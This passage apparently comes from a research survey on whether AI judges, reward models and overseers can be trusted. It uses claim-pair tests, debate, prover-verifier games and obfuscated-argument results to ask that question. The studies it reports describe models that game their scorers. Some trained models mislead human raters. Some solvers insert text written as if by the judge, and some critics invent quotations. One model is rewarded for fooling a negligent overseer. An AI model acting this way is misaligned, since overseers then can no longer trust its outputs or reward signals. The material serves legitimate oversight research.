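The 94% comes from a deliberately difficult setting. Zhou told the model to answer in a fixed format without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. When it could reason first, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was only nine points. Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If A is the share of answers that are right, the judge's pass rate is At + (1 − A)f, so

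pass rate − A = (1 − A)f − A(1 − t) ≤ 1 − A.

If a model is right 84% of the time, the judge's pass rate can overstate its accuracy by at most 16 points. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so no result could break this bound as written, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The experiment did show how close training can come to the limit. With accuracy at 21%, the limit was 79 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy reached 73.5.

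Training does not always find such a weakness. Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both model and judge, and the pass rate rose without better accuracy in only three of five runs. The effect can also occur without training. With one code answer per problem, the judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 points. When the judge chose one of 16 answers as the best, the gap was 59 points, and the chosen programs passed their tests hardly more often than the single answers had.

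### When the judge has to answer first

Zhou's explanation is that a judge shown an answer scores its plausibility rather than its correctness. The best evidence comes from varying when the judge works out its own answer. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers that training had produced when it was told to recompute the answer and reject the one it was given if uncertain, but it accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was given.

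A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems, so a rate of 71.9% means that the answer being checked influenced the judge's supposed recomputation.

Having the judge answer first works well when it can solve the problem. Here it could solve 93% of the problems, because it was allowed to reason and the model that wrote the answers was not. On the harder coding problems, answering first lowered the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 59 to 64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. So the method is weakest on questions that the judge can't answer unaided, which is where a scorer is most needed.

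It also removes most double acceptances, more or less by design. A judge that has written "not prime" will not accept "prime" in the same session, and it accepts both claims across two sessions only if its own answer changes. But a judge that answers before reading the arguments can't learn from them. If it guesses that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime and then accepts only claims that match its guess, it will reject the correct claim even when shown Cole's factors.

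When Zhou used the judge's independent answers as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward no longer encouraged convincing mistakes, but the trained model's accuracy at maths stayed essentially flat.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons at length holds up better when a model is trained against it. They used general requests that have no single correct answer, such as essays. The reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model. They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, some with written reasoning and some without. Finally, they trained three models against the smaller judges and had the reference judge score the results.

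Nearly every model eventually scored close to the maximum with the judge it trained against. When that judge did not reason, the reference judge's scores rose and then fell, the usual pattern of reward hacking. A larger judge delayed the fall but did not prevent it. When the judge had learned from the reference judge's reasoning, with the reference judge set to reason at length, both judges' scores kept rising.

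When the researchers read the outputs, they found that one model, Llama-3.1-8B, had learned a way to get high scores from the reference judge without doing what the user asked. It did this in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to rule out the trick, but it still worked. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, judged here by GPT-4.1, the trained model beat the baseline about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

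For comparison, the table below gives the judges' ordinary test results, measured as each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of outputs. A score of 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Reference judge's scores during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
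| 8B, reasoning, no examples from the reference judge | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with such examples | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, with such examples | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The 4B judge agreed least with the reference judge, but the models trained against it scored far better with the reference judge than those trained against either 14B judge. Agreement on a fixed set is a poor predictor of what a model will find when it searches for high scores. A double acceptance rate measured on a fixed set of arguments may have the same weakness.

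These scores measured quality, so high scores for two contradictory essays would not necessarily be an error. But an output that scores well without addressing the request could presumably also be paired with either answer to a factual question and still score well. Liu and colleagues did not test that.

### The dispute over misleading people

Many reward models are built to approximate human judgment, so a model that learns to get undeserved high scores from a reward model might also mislead people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model built from human ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this training can teach models to mislead people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

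Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Then 35 readers judged whether the answers were correct, with three minutes per passage, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

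| Task and reward | Wrong outputs people accepted before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. The trained models chose or invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that people wrote to check them.

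Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the experiment does not show ordinary training having this effect, though they do not doubt that training on human feedback can. In the code for the passage task, they found that the reward model saw the question, the answers and the argument but not the passage, so it could not recognize the right answer. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens, or word pieces, of passages that averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.

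When they reran the original set-up, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model gave the same letter for about 98% of questions, A in some runs and B in others. This is close to an accidental test of the scorer on both sides of a question. If the right answers were split evenly between the two letters, the model was arguing for a false answer about half the time while its reward rose.

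Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking did not return. This contradicts their claim that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking. The newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered.

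Chandna and colleagues first posted the critique in December 2025, together with a reply from the original researchers. The researchers replied that flawed reward models were part of the design, and that they had neither told the model to deceive nor rewarded it for deceiving people. They also said that many training systems shorten their inputs, and that busy human raters can't check a long article either. The comparison with human raters is imperfect, because the people in the study had three minutes with the passage while the reward model was given none of it. Their original paper had also presented its set-up as standard practice, without mentioning the shortening.

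Nobody has repeated the human part of the experiment. The measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models, but the passage results are weak evidence about a reward model that can see what it is grading. The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions in that task were also cut short. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it, but they would be surprised if the missing text explained most of the effect.

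### Training with an opponent

If a judge mostly scores plausibility, an opponent might help by pointing out what is wrong with a plausible answer. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this in August 2026. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, learned to answer competition-style maths problems as the solver and to write short critiques of the solutions as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and critique and decided whether the final answer was right.

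The judge gave eight verdicts on each answer. The solver's reward was r, the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − r. The judge never changed. The baseline, in which the same judge saw only the solution, closely resembles a consultancy in which the advocate picks its own side. The researchers kept an answer key for measurement and used it as a reward in only one comparison run.

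In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver relied on shortcuts, wrote with more authority than its work justified, and declared problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text written as if by the judge or a critic. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it did not adopt the baseline solver's other tricks. Its accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

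The researchers measured that tracking with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. It is closely related to the truth advantage. If A is the share of answers that are right and p the share the judge accepts,

correlation = (t − f) × √( A(1 − A) / p(1 − p) ).

Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with the critic and 77.3% with the answer key as reward. The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the baseline and the answer key, or about 45%. The gain is small in absolute terms, and the answer-key figure rests on a single run. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method whose accuracy holds up if they train too long.

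Kenton and colleagues also tried having the judge choose between two of the solver's own solutions, but the solver exploited this setup faster than the baseline. Critics that did not learn alongside the solver gave no improvement either. The benefit seems to come from an opponent that has an incentive to find mistakes and can adapt as the solver changes.

In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, with or without a critic, and accuracy rose to about its usual peak. The researchers suspect that solving the problem was the easier way to win. If so, this judge was at first easier to convince with correct answers than with wrong ones, which helped training, and the harm came later, after the solver had found other ways to convince it.

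### The critic exploits the judge too

With no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong. The judge treated length as a sign of quality. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally still dominated. A short limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

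Instructions to be honest did not restrain the critics. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions and criticize only errors that mattered. That critic often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, when it behaved just like a critic told to find fault. Its reward was higher whenever the solver lost, and training on that reward overrode the instructions.

The researchers also weakened the judge by taking away its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver answer the critique made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and final accuracy nearly matched that with the stronger judge. This helped even though the solver was also dishonest, and its replies included accusations and text in capital letters.

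A critic did reasonably well when the researchers used the answer key to reward it for classifying solutions correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change, or too noisy for the critic to learn from.

Other debate experiments are less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues that also trained debaters on maths. Accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training, but they do not test whether this explains the different result. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which involved no training, found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

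### Training the verifier as well

In the DeepMind experiment, the judge stayed fixed while both players learned to influence it. Another approach trains the judge too. For language models, training a verifier against a deceptive prover dates to the work on prover-verifier games that Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024.

Their game has a small verifier and two provers. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that it accepts. After each round, the verifier trains on the provers' solutions, labeled as correct or incorrect, and the provers then train against the improved verifier. In the terms used here, the helpful prover tries to raise t and the sneaky prover tries to raise f, while the verifier learns to keep t and f apart. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people checking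 the helpful prover's solutions under a time limit became more accurate.

The method needs those labels to determine which prover to reward and which of the verifier's acceptances was a mistake. A double acceptance alone doesn't show which one was wrong. Developers could train a verifier this way on problems with known answers and hope that its resistance carries over to open problems, but the 2024 maths experiments could not establish whether it does.

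### One advocate or two

In a debate, an opponent also changes what the judge learns before deciding. Rahman and colleagues tested this in 2025 with disputed factual claims about COVID-19. They grouped people by mainstream or sceptical beliefs, then gave them either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides. People judged the claims more accurately with two advisers, and those with mainstream beliefs improved the most.

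Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), using less familiar subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both the debaters and the consultant. The five experiments with people had 507 participants.

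After a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a change unlikely to be due to chance. After a consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Since the consultant argued for each statement in separate sessions, the second result means a truth advantage of about −2.5 points, so the consultant was essentially as persuasive when arguing for the false statement as for the true one.

The comparison between the two methods is less certain than those figures suggest. Judging by the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so chance could easily produce a nine-point difference in final accuracy. The debate group also started well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their own statistical test does not support that claim.

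Debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. In one condition, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the second change could be due to chance. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, while the human judges mostly did not, so with AI judges there were fewer wrong answers for debate to correct and more right ones for it to overturn. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a minority with the wrong answer did. Adding judges did not significantly improve the AI panels.

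Even where debate helps, the same judge may still accept both claims when each comes alone.

### Does training for consistency mend a scorer?

Developers could penalize double acceptance more directly by training a scorer on many claim pairs to accept only one claim from each. None of the experiments above did this and then measured whether the scorer had become more accurate, so the case for or against it rests mainly on argument.

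In the closest measurements, making a model's outputs more consistent did little for accuracy. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's probabilities to remove contradictions, its forecasts became no more accurate. Wang and colleagues cut one judge's inconsistent comparisons by more than two thirds, and its accuracy rose by about one point. However, both studies changed how a model's outputs were combined, without training the model itself.

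To see what the training would have to achieve, take the scorer from the earlier example, which accepts both sides in 30 of 200 pairs and has t = 88% and f = 17%. Suppose training removes all 30 double acceptances and changes no other verdict.

| Claim still accepted in the 30 pairs | t | f | Truth advantage | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (before training) | 88.0% | 17.0% | 71 points | 34 of 210 |
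| Always the true one | 88.0% | 2.0% | 86 points | 4 of 180 |
| True in 15, false in 15 | 80.5% | 9.5% | 71 points | 19 of 180 |
| Always the false one | 73.0% | 17.0% | 56 points | 34 of 180 |

All three trained scorers have a double acceptance rate of zero. If a scorer picks sides at random, it makes fewer false acceptances but loses equally many true ones, so its truth advantage does not change. The 15 remaining mistakes are also harder to find, because an expert would have to search 180 pairs that all look the same, rather than the 30 suspicious pairs that could be singled out before training.

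Training would improve the truth advantage if the scorer could judge claims more accurately than its verdicts showed. Zhou's judge could solve most of the problems on which it accepted wrong answers, and a penalty for contradictions might push such a judge to use that ability, which is the best reason to try it. But a scorer can avoid the penalty with any rule that separates a claim from its negation, and some rules are much easier to learn than the truth. It could accept whichever sentence lacks a "not", or whichever claim sounds more familiar.

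The scorer could also become consistent by ignoring the arguments and always favoring the answer it would have picked without them. A model trained against that scorer could no longer get both sides of a question endorsed, but it would learn to give whichever answer the scorer already favored. On questions that the scorer gets wrong, training would penalize correct answers, however good the arguments for them.

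## How much does passing the test say about overall reliability?

A scorer that passes the test rarely contradicts itself, but it may still be wrong about most claims. Passing is evidence of reliability when testers also know that the scorer accepts nearly all true claims. Even then, the evidence applies only to claims and advocates like those in the test.

### The objection and Barstad's reply

Barstad conceded to johnswentworth that a scoring rule can avoid contradictions and still reward false claims. But he argued that, under the proposed restrictions, the most likely explanation for a rule passing the test would be that it rewards true ones.

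Barstad lists three possible reasons why a rule has little wiggle room, meaning that arguments for contradictory conclusions can't both score highly. The rule may pick out the human judgements that are reliable, it may be intelligent enough to reason towards particular conclusions, or its code may be biased towards certain conclusions. The proposed cap on code length is meant to rule out the last two, leaving reliable human judgement as the only explanation.

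The chance that a passing rule rewards truth depends heavily on how many consistently biased rules the restrictions exclude. Suppose that 10 out of 100 candidate rules reward truth, and that all 10 pass. If 60 of the other 90 also pass because they are consistently biased, a passing rule has a 14% chance (10 in 70) of rewarding truth. If the restrictions exclude all but two of those 60, the chance rises to 83% (10 in 12).

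A rule that is right in general but wrong on chosen subjects needs extra code for its exceptions, which the cap penalises. Barstad compares such a rule to a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons, which is harder to make than a bowl that never leaks. Because true claims are connected, a rule that supports a false conclusion will also tend to support another claim that contradicts it, or a prediction that a cheap experiment can refute.

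This reasoning works better against deliberate bias than against honest mistakes. johnswentworth asked why the restrictions would help if "the humans themselves don't really understand what they're doing", and Barstad's answer doesn't fully address this. The scoring rules rely on separate systems that predict what human reviewers would say, and those systems don't count towards the length of the code. If the reviewers share a mistaken belief, a rule can therefore inherit it without getting any longer.

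In 1980, most doctors believed that acid and stress caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later showed that a bacterium causes most of them. A rule that gave high scores to claims competent doctors in 1980 would agree with would have been short, general and right about most of medicine. It would also have accepted "bacteria do not cause most stomach ulcers" and rejected the negation. Barstad's higher-level check looks for two permitted rules that support opposite conclusions. It would have found no such pair if every rule relied on the same predictions of what those doctors would agree with.

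Experiments eventually exposed the mistake about ulcers, but the main reason for using the test is to assess claims that nobody can check yet. The reply therefore gives some reason to think a pass isn't the result of sabotage, but much less reason to think it isn't the result of a common error.

### The premise that connects consistency to truth

Consistency becomes evidence of truth if advocates can nearly always argue true claims successfully to the scorer. A scorer that accepts nearly every true claim, and only one claim from each pair, must be rejecting the false ones. The identity for the acceptance rates makes this exact:

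f = D − N + (1 − t), so f ≤ D + (1 − t).

A low double acceptance rate (D) therefore guarantees a low false acceptance rate (f) only if the true acceptance rate (t) is high. Suppose a scorer accepts both claims in 2% of pairs and neither in 3%. The following five scorers would all produce those rates.

| True claims accepted (t) | False claims accepted (f) | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 95 points |
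| 90% | 9% | 81 points |
| 70% | 29% | 41 points |
| 50% | 49% | 1 point |
| 2% | 97% | −95 points |

The premise needs support from labelled claims or from the nature of the subject. In the Datalog task, for example, every true answer has a certificate that a program can check. A claim about a drug's long-term safety may have no such certificate, because nobody has collected the data.

A good argument can persuade a judge only if an advocate finds it. Mersenne wrongly called 2⁶⁷ − 1 prime in 1644, but nobody could have shown a judge its factors in 1800, because nobody had found them yet.

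The scorer must also respond to the argument. The ulcer rule breaks the premise because no evidence for the bacterium would change its verdict. Recent judges sometimes fall well short of the premise too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted only 25% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's true answers on Humanity's Last Exam. With t that low, f could be as high as 75% even if the judge never endorsed contradictory claims.

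### Arguments too long to check

Some arguments can lead even a fair judge to endorse contradictory claims. Suppose an advocate presents a thousand-step argument for a false claim, and one step is wrong, but nobody knows which, including the advocate. A judge with time to check 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. In another session, an advocate presents an equally long but correct argument for the true claim, and the judge finds nothing wrong there either.

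If the judge accepts any argument in which it finds no mistake, it will accept both claims 98% of the time. If it distrusts all arguments of this length, it will reject both. It has almost no truth advantage in either case, although the distrustful judge would pass a test that counted only how often it accepts both claims.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments with human debaters and judges in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but in which neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument.

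Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published its factors, but standard tests quickly show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X except RSA-2048 itself. If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime.

At least one of the steps is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could always tell whether a factor lay below X could find the smaller factor by testing roughly a thousand values of X, halving the range each time. So the honest debater would have to factor the number to win a debate about whether it is prime.

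Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because factoring is known to be much harder than checking a primality test. The judge can learn that failing to find a factor proves little. They had more trouble with physics questions, such as those about icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a debater could build an obfuscated argument for a wrong answer to every physics question they studied.

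Such arguments use sub-claims that are probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the sub-claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. But each one sounds reasonable, and neither debater knows which are false. Honest arguments were hard to distinguish from these. Two honest arguments already had around 30 steps when less than half of each was written out, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

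Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust a long argument only when random checks would probably expose a mistake. The argument must be short enough to check, or robust enough that only many mistakes could make it wrong. Suppose the conclusion in the thousand-step example could be false only if at least 10% of the steps were wrong. If it were false, 20 random checks would expose a mistake at least 88% of the time.

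Obfuscation can also produce a misleading pass. Suppose the false claim has a short, plausible argument and the true claim has only a long, fragile one. A cautious judge will accept the false claim and reject the true one. The judge hasn't contradicted itself, so the test records an ordinary split pair.

### Giving up completeness to keep soundness

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate format that deals with obfuscated arguments by rejecting some true claims. A prover breaks a claim into sub-claims. An opponent, the estimator, only has to give each sub-claim a probability, not find the mistake. The prover then says whether one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If neither player can locate a mistake, the estimator wins.

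This removes the advantage of hiding a mistake so well that even the prover can't find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator needs little more computing power than the prover to give probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth. On average, a dishonest prover can't pick out an estimate that is badly wrong.

An honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims. A chain of 100 independent, necessary steps isn't stable, because if each step's probability falls from 100% to 99%, the chance that they all hold falls to 37%. The same drop would hardly affect an argument that fails only if 40 out of 100 observations are wrong.

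The format rejects a true claim if all of the prover's workable arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this necessary, because their format can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. A scorer built on this format should therefore accept few false claims, but nobody knows how many true ones it would reject.

These results are theorems about idealised players, not measurements. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly. The main results cover only questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that somebody could check with access to human judgement. Applying them to claim pairs therefore means assuming that the true claim always has such a proof.

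### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a scorer does not accept both claims in any of 300 independent pairs. If its true rate of accepting both were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. (The Wilson interval gives an upper limit of 1.3% because it is two-sided.) To lower the bound to 0.1%, they would need the same result on about 3,000 pairs.

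The bound assumes that the pairs are independent. If testers make 300 pairs from 30 templates, and all the pairs from one template tend to succeed or fail together, the test may give little more information than 30 independent pairs would. The bound would then be nearly 10%. The bound also applies only to the kinds of claims and advocates in the test. A result from school mathematics with a prompted advocate doesn't bound the error rate on drug safety, or against an advocate trained on the scorer.

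Even a rate well below the bound can matter in training. Suppose each argument for a false claim has a 0.1% chance of being accepted. With one attempt per side, at least 74% of tests on 300 pairs would produce no double acceptances. But over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one argument is accepted is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, so 63% may be too high for a single question. In the extreme case, the 0.1% could come from a weakness that makes every attempt succeed on one question in a thousand. A thousand attempts at any other question would then all fail. However, a training run with 100,000 questions would include about 100 with the weakness, and the scorer would reward every false answer to them.

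Any scorer will look reliable if the AI arguing for the contradictory claims is weak or unwilling, so all of these figures also assume that it really tries. Barstad notes in *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* that the search for high-scoring AIs might never find one that really tries on every request.

Testers can check an advocate's ability by running it against a scorer with a planted fault. If the advocate misses the fault, its failure to fool the real scorer is weak evidence that that scorer is reliable. Willingness is harder to check, because an advocate that can tell the two scorers apart might exploit the planted fault and still hold back in the real test.

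### Adding mistakes to real answers

Tests with known answers can show whether a scorer favours truth. Even on hard tasks, testers can get partly known answers by making a real answer worse, because they then know which version is better. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes a randomised trial of this kind.

A person or a model adds a subtle mistake to an existing answer. The testers need to know only that the change made the answer worse, not whether the original was perfect. An evaluator then sees one version, chosen at random, and has to say whether it is the original or the altered one or, better, find the mistake. Some evaluators work alone and others have help from an AI system, so the trial also measures whether the help works.

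Leike and colleagues used the method in a 2022 experiment with summaries. People found more flaws when they could read critiques written by a language model. This was true of AI-written summaries, ordinary human-written summaries and summaries to which people had deliberately added a flaw. Leike described the effect as fairly small.

An audience member objected that an evaluator might notice signs of tampering rather than the mistake itself. Leike agreed that planted mistakes should resemble natural ones and said it was an open question how much this would matter in practice. An AI assistant might also recognise the kind of text a model writes when asked to insert a mistake. Another problem arose in the summary experiment, where people tended to introduce flaws that were easy to find.

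The original answer and the altered one aren't a claim pair, since both may be wrong. Accepting both isn't necessarily a contradiction. But a scorer that accepts 80% of the originals and 78% of the altered versions detects almost none of the planted mistakes. Claim pairs can't show how well a scorer detects a particular kind of mistake, but they can expose mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

Both tests could miss a shared false belief. For example, a doctor trying to add an error to a medical answer in 1980 wouldn't have thought of blaming ulcers on acid, because most doctors then believed acid caused them.

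Leike contrasts this trial with sandwiching, in which a less expert evaluator supervises a model on tasks that experts can grade. Sandwiching measures accuracy more fully, but only on tasks for which trusted experts exist.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, in effect add an answer key to the claim-pair test. An AI agent argues for the right answer in one session and a wrong one in another. Let p be the judge's probability for the right answer after the agent argues for it, and q its probability for the wrong answer after the agent argues for that. Then

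agent score difference = log p − log q.

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. A positive difference means the agent would score better by arguing for the truth. The probabilities add up to 1.4, so the judge has endorsed both answers, but it still favours the right one.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong measure. A judge that accepts whatever the agent chooses to say would have been more than 90% accurate on a sample of school maths problems, because the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. But the judge would accept a lie just as readily, so its agent score difference would be zero. In a claim-pair test, it would accept both answers every time.

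The demonstration used 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and three models from 2024 as agents. Its results use another scoring formula in place of the logarithms. This formula simplifies to 2(p − q), so halving a score gives the truth advantage, measured in probabilities instead of verdicts.

| Format | Agent score difference | p − q |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
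| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| One advocate, judge asks questions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |

The last two rows each cover four versions of the format. Debate did best, but only slightly better than the judge answering alone, probably because GPT-4o mini could already solve many of the problems. The judge answering alone would pass any test for contradictions, since its two probabilities add up to one by construction.

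Scores were surprisingly low when judges could ask questions, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that conversation makes a judge easier to manipulate. But the advocates also had different instructions. Those who took questions were told that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. Those who gave a single argument were told that an opponent would argue the other side. This difference may explain some of the gap in scores, and the result is only a demonstration because it comes from one judge and 100 questions.

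The agent score difference shows which side has the advantage, which unlabelled claim pairs can't show, but it can hide contradictions. A judge that gives the two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 has the same score difference as one that gives them 0.4 and 0.3, because the ratios are equal. But at a cut-off of 0.5, the first judge accepts both answers and the second rejects both. Testers who have labels should therefore also report the sum of the two probabilities.

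An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose p − q is 80 points on 99 questions and −90 points on one. The average is about 78 points, but a model that can recognise that one question does better by lying on it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore suggest examining the worst cases in future tests.

### Rewarding a model for fooling an overseer

An experiment based on the party game Codenames gave a model an explicit incentive to exploit its scorer's faults. The model was Llama 2 7B, a small language model that is now long out of date. It saw six good words and four bad words and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words, starting with the closest in meaning to the clue, and stopped at the first bad one. The real score was the number of good words guessed.

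During training, the player's reward came from an overseer that estimated this score. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, so it overrated clues that pointed to them. In some runs, the researchers also rewarded the player for scoring well with the negligent overseer and badly with one that checked every word.

| Training | Real score | Overseer's estimate | Correct estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
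| Careful overseer | 3.29 | 3.29 | 100% |
| Negligent overseer | 2.78 | 4.22 | 43% |
| Negligent overseer, reward for fooling it | 1.73 | 4.00 | 25% |

The incentive lowered the real score by 1.05 points but the estimate by only 0.22, so the negligent overseer would hardly notice a large loss of quality. With the careful overseer, the incentive made no difference because there was nothing to exploit.

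The researchers also added a critic, a second model that learned to name bad words the program might guess too early. The overseer only had to check the critic's objections. With the critic, the negligent overseer judged 91% of the clues correctly whether or not the player had an incentive to fool it. The critic was much less help to an overseer that underestimated how close some bad words were to the clue, because a critic can point out what an overseer missed but can't correct the standard the overseer uses to judge its objections. That overseer was right 72% of the time without the incentive and 65% with it.

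A simple search that chose the best of eight random clues was a stronger attack than the trained player. It lowered the real score to 1.12 while the negligent overseer's estimate stayed at 3.83. A reward model or verifier that passes the test against one trained advocate may likewise have weaknesses that another method would find.

This design can expose failures that involve no contradiction, because it compares the scorer with a better one. When nobody has the answers, it can't test the best available scorer, but claim pairs can. The game's overseers were short programs with known faults, so the results show how the method works rather than how often real judges fail. Testers could train a strong advocate with the same incentive on labelled claims, then use it on claim pairs that nobody can label.

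### What a pass or a failure supports

| Result | Conditions | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fails: accepts both claims in a share D of pairs | Checked pairs, repeated sessions | The scorer accepts the false claim in at least a share D of pairs like these. Finding out which claim is false takes outside evidence. |
| Fails | Unchecked pairs, or one session per claim | The cause may be a faulty pair or noise. |
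| Fails against a trained advocate but passes on bare claims | Checked pairs, repeated sessions | The scorer is a risky training reward for these claims. It may still be useful for grading work that nobody has optimised against it. |
| Passes | Bare claims only | The scorer rarely accepts both claims when nobody argues for them. Its resistance to persuasion is unknown. |
| Passes: accepts both claims in none of 300 pairs | Independent pairs, strong advocates with equal effort | The double acceptance rate is below about 1% for similar claims, advocates and numbers of attempts. The scorer may still favour falsehood. |
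| Passes, with the same result | As above, and the scorer accepts at least 95% of true claims of the same kind | It accepts at most about 6% of the false claims. |
| Passes but rejects both claims in many pairs | Strong advocates with equal effort | The scorer is cautious or can't follow the arguments. It may be rejecting many true claims. |
| Passes | The advocate missed a planted fault or refused to argue many of the claims | Almost nothing about how the scorer would resist a capable advocate. |
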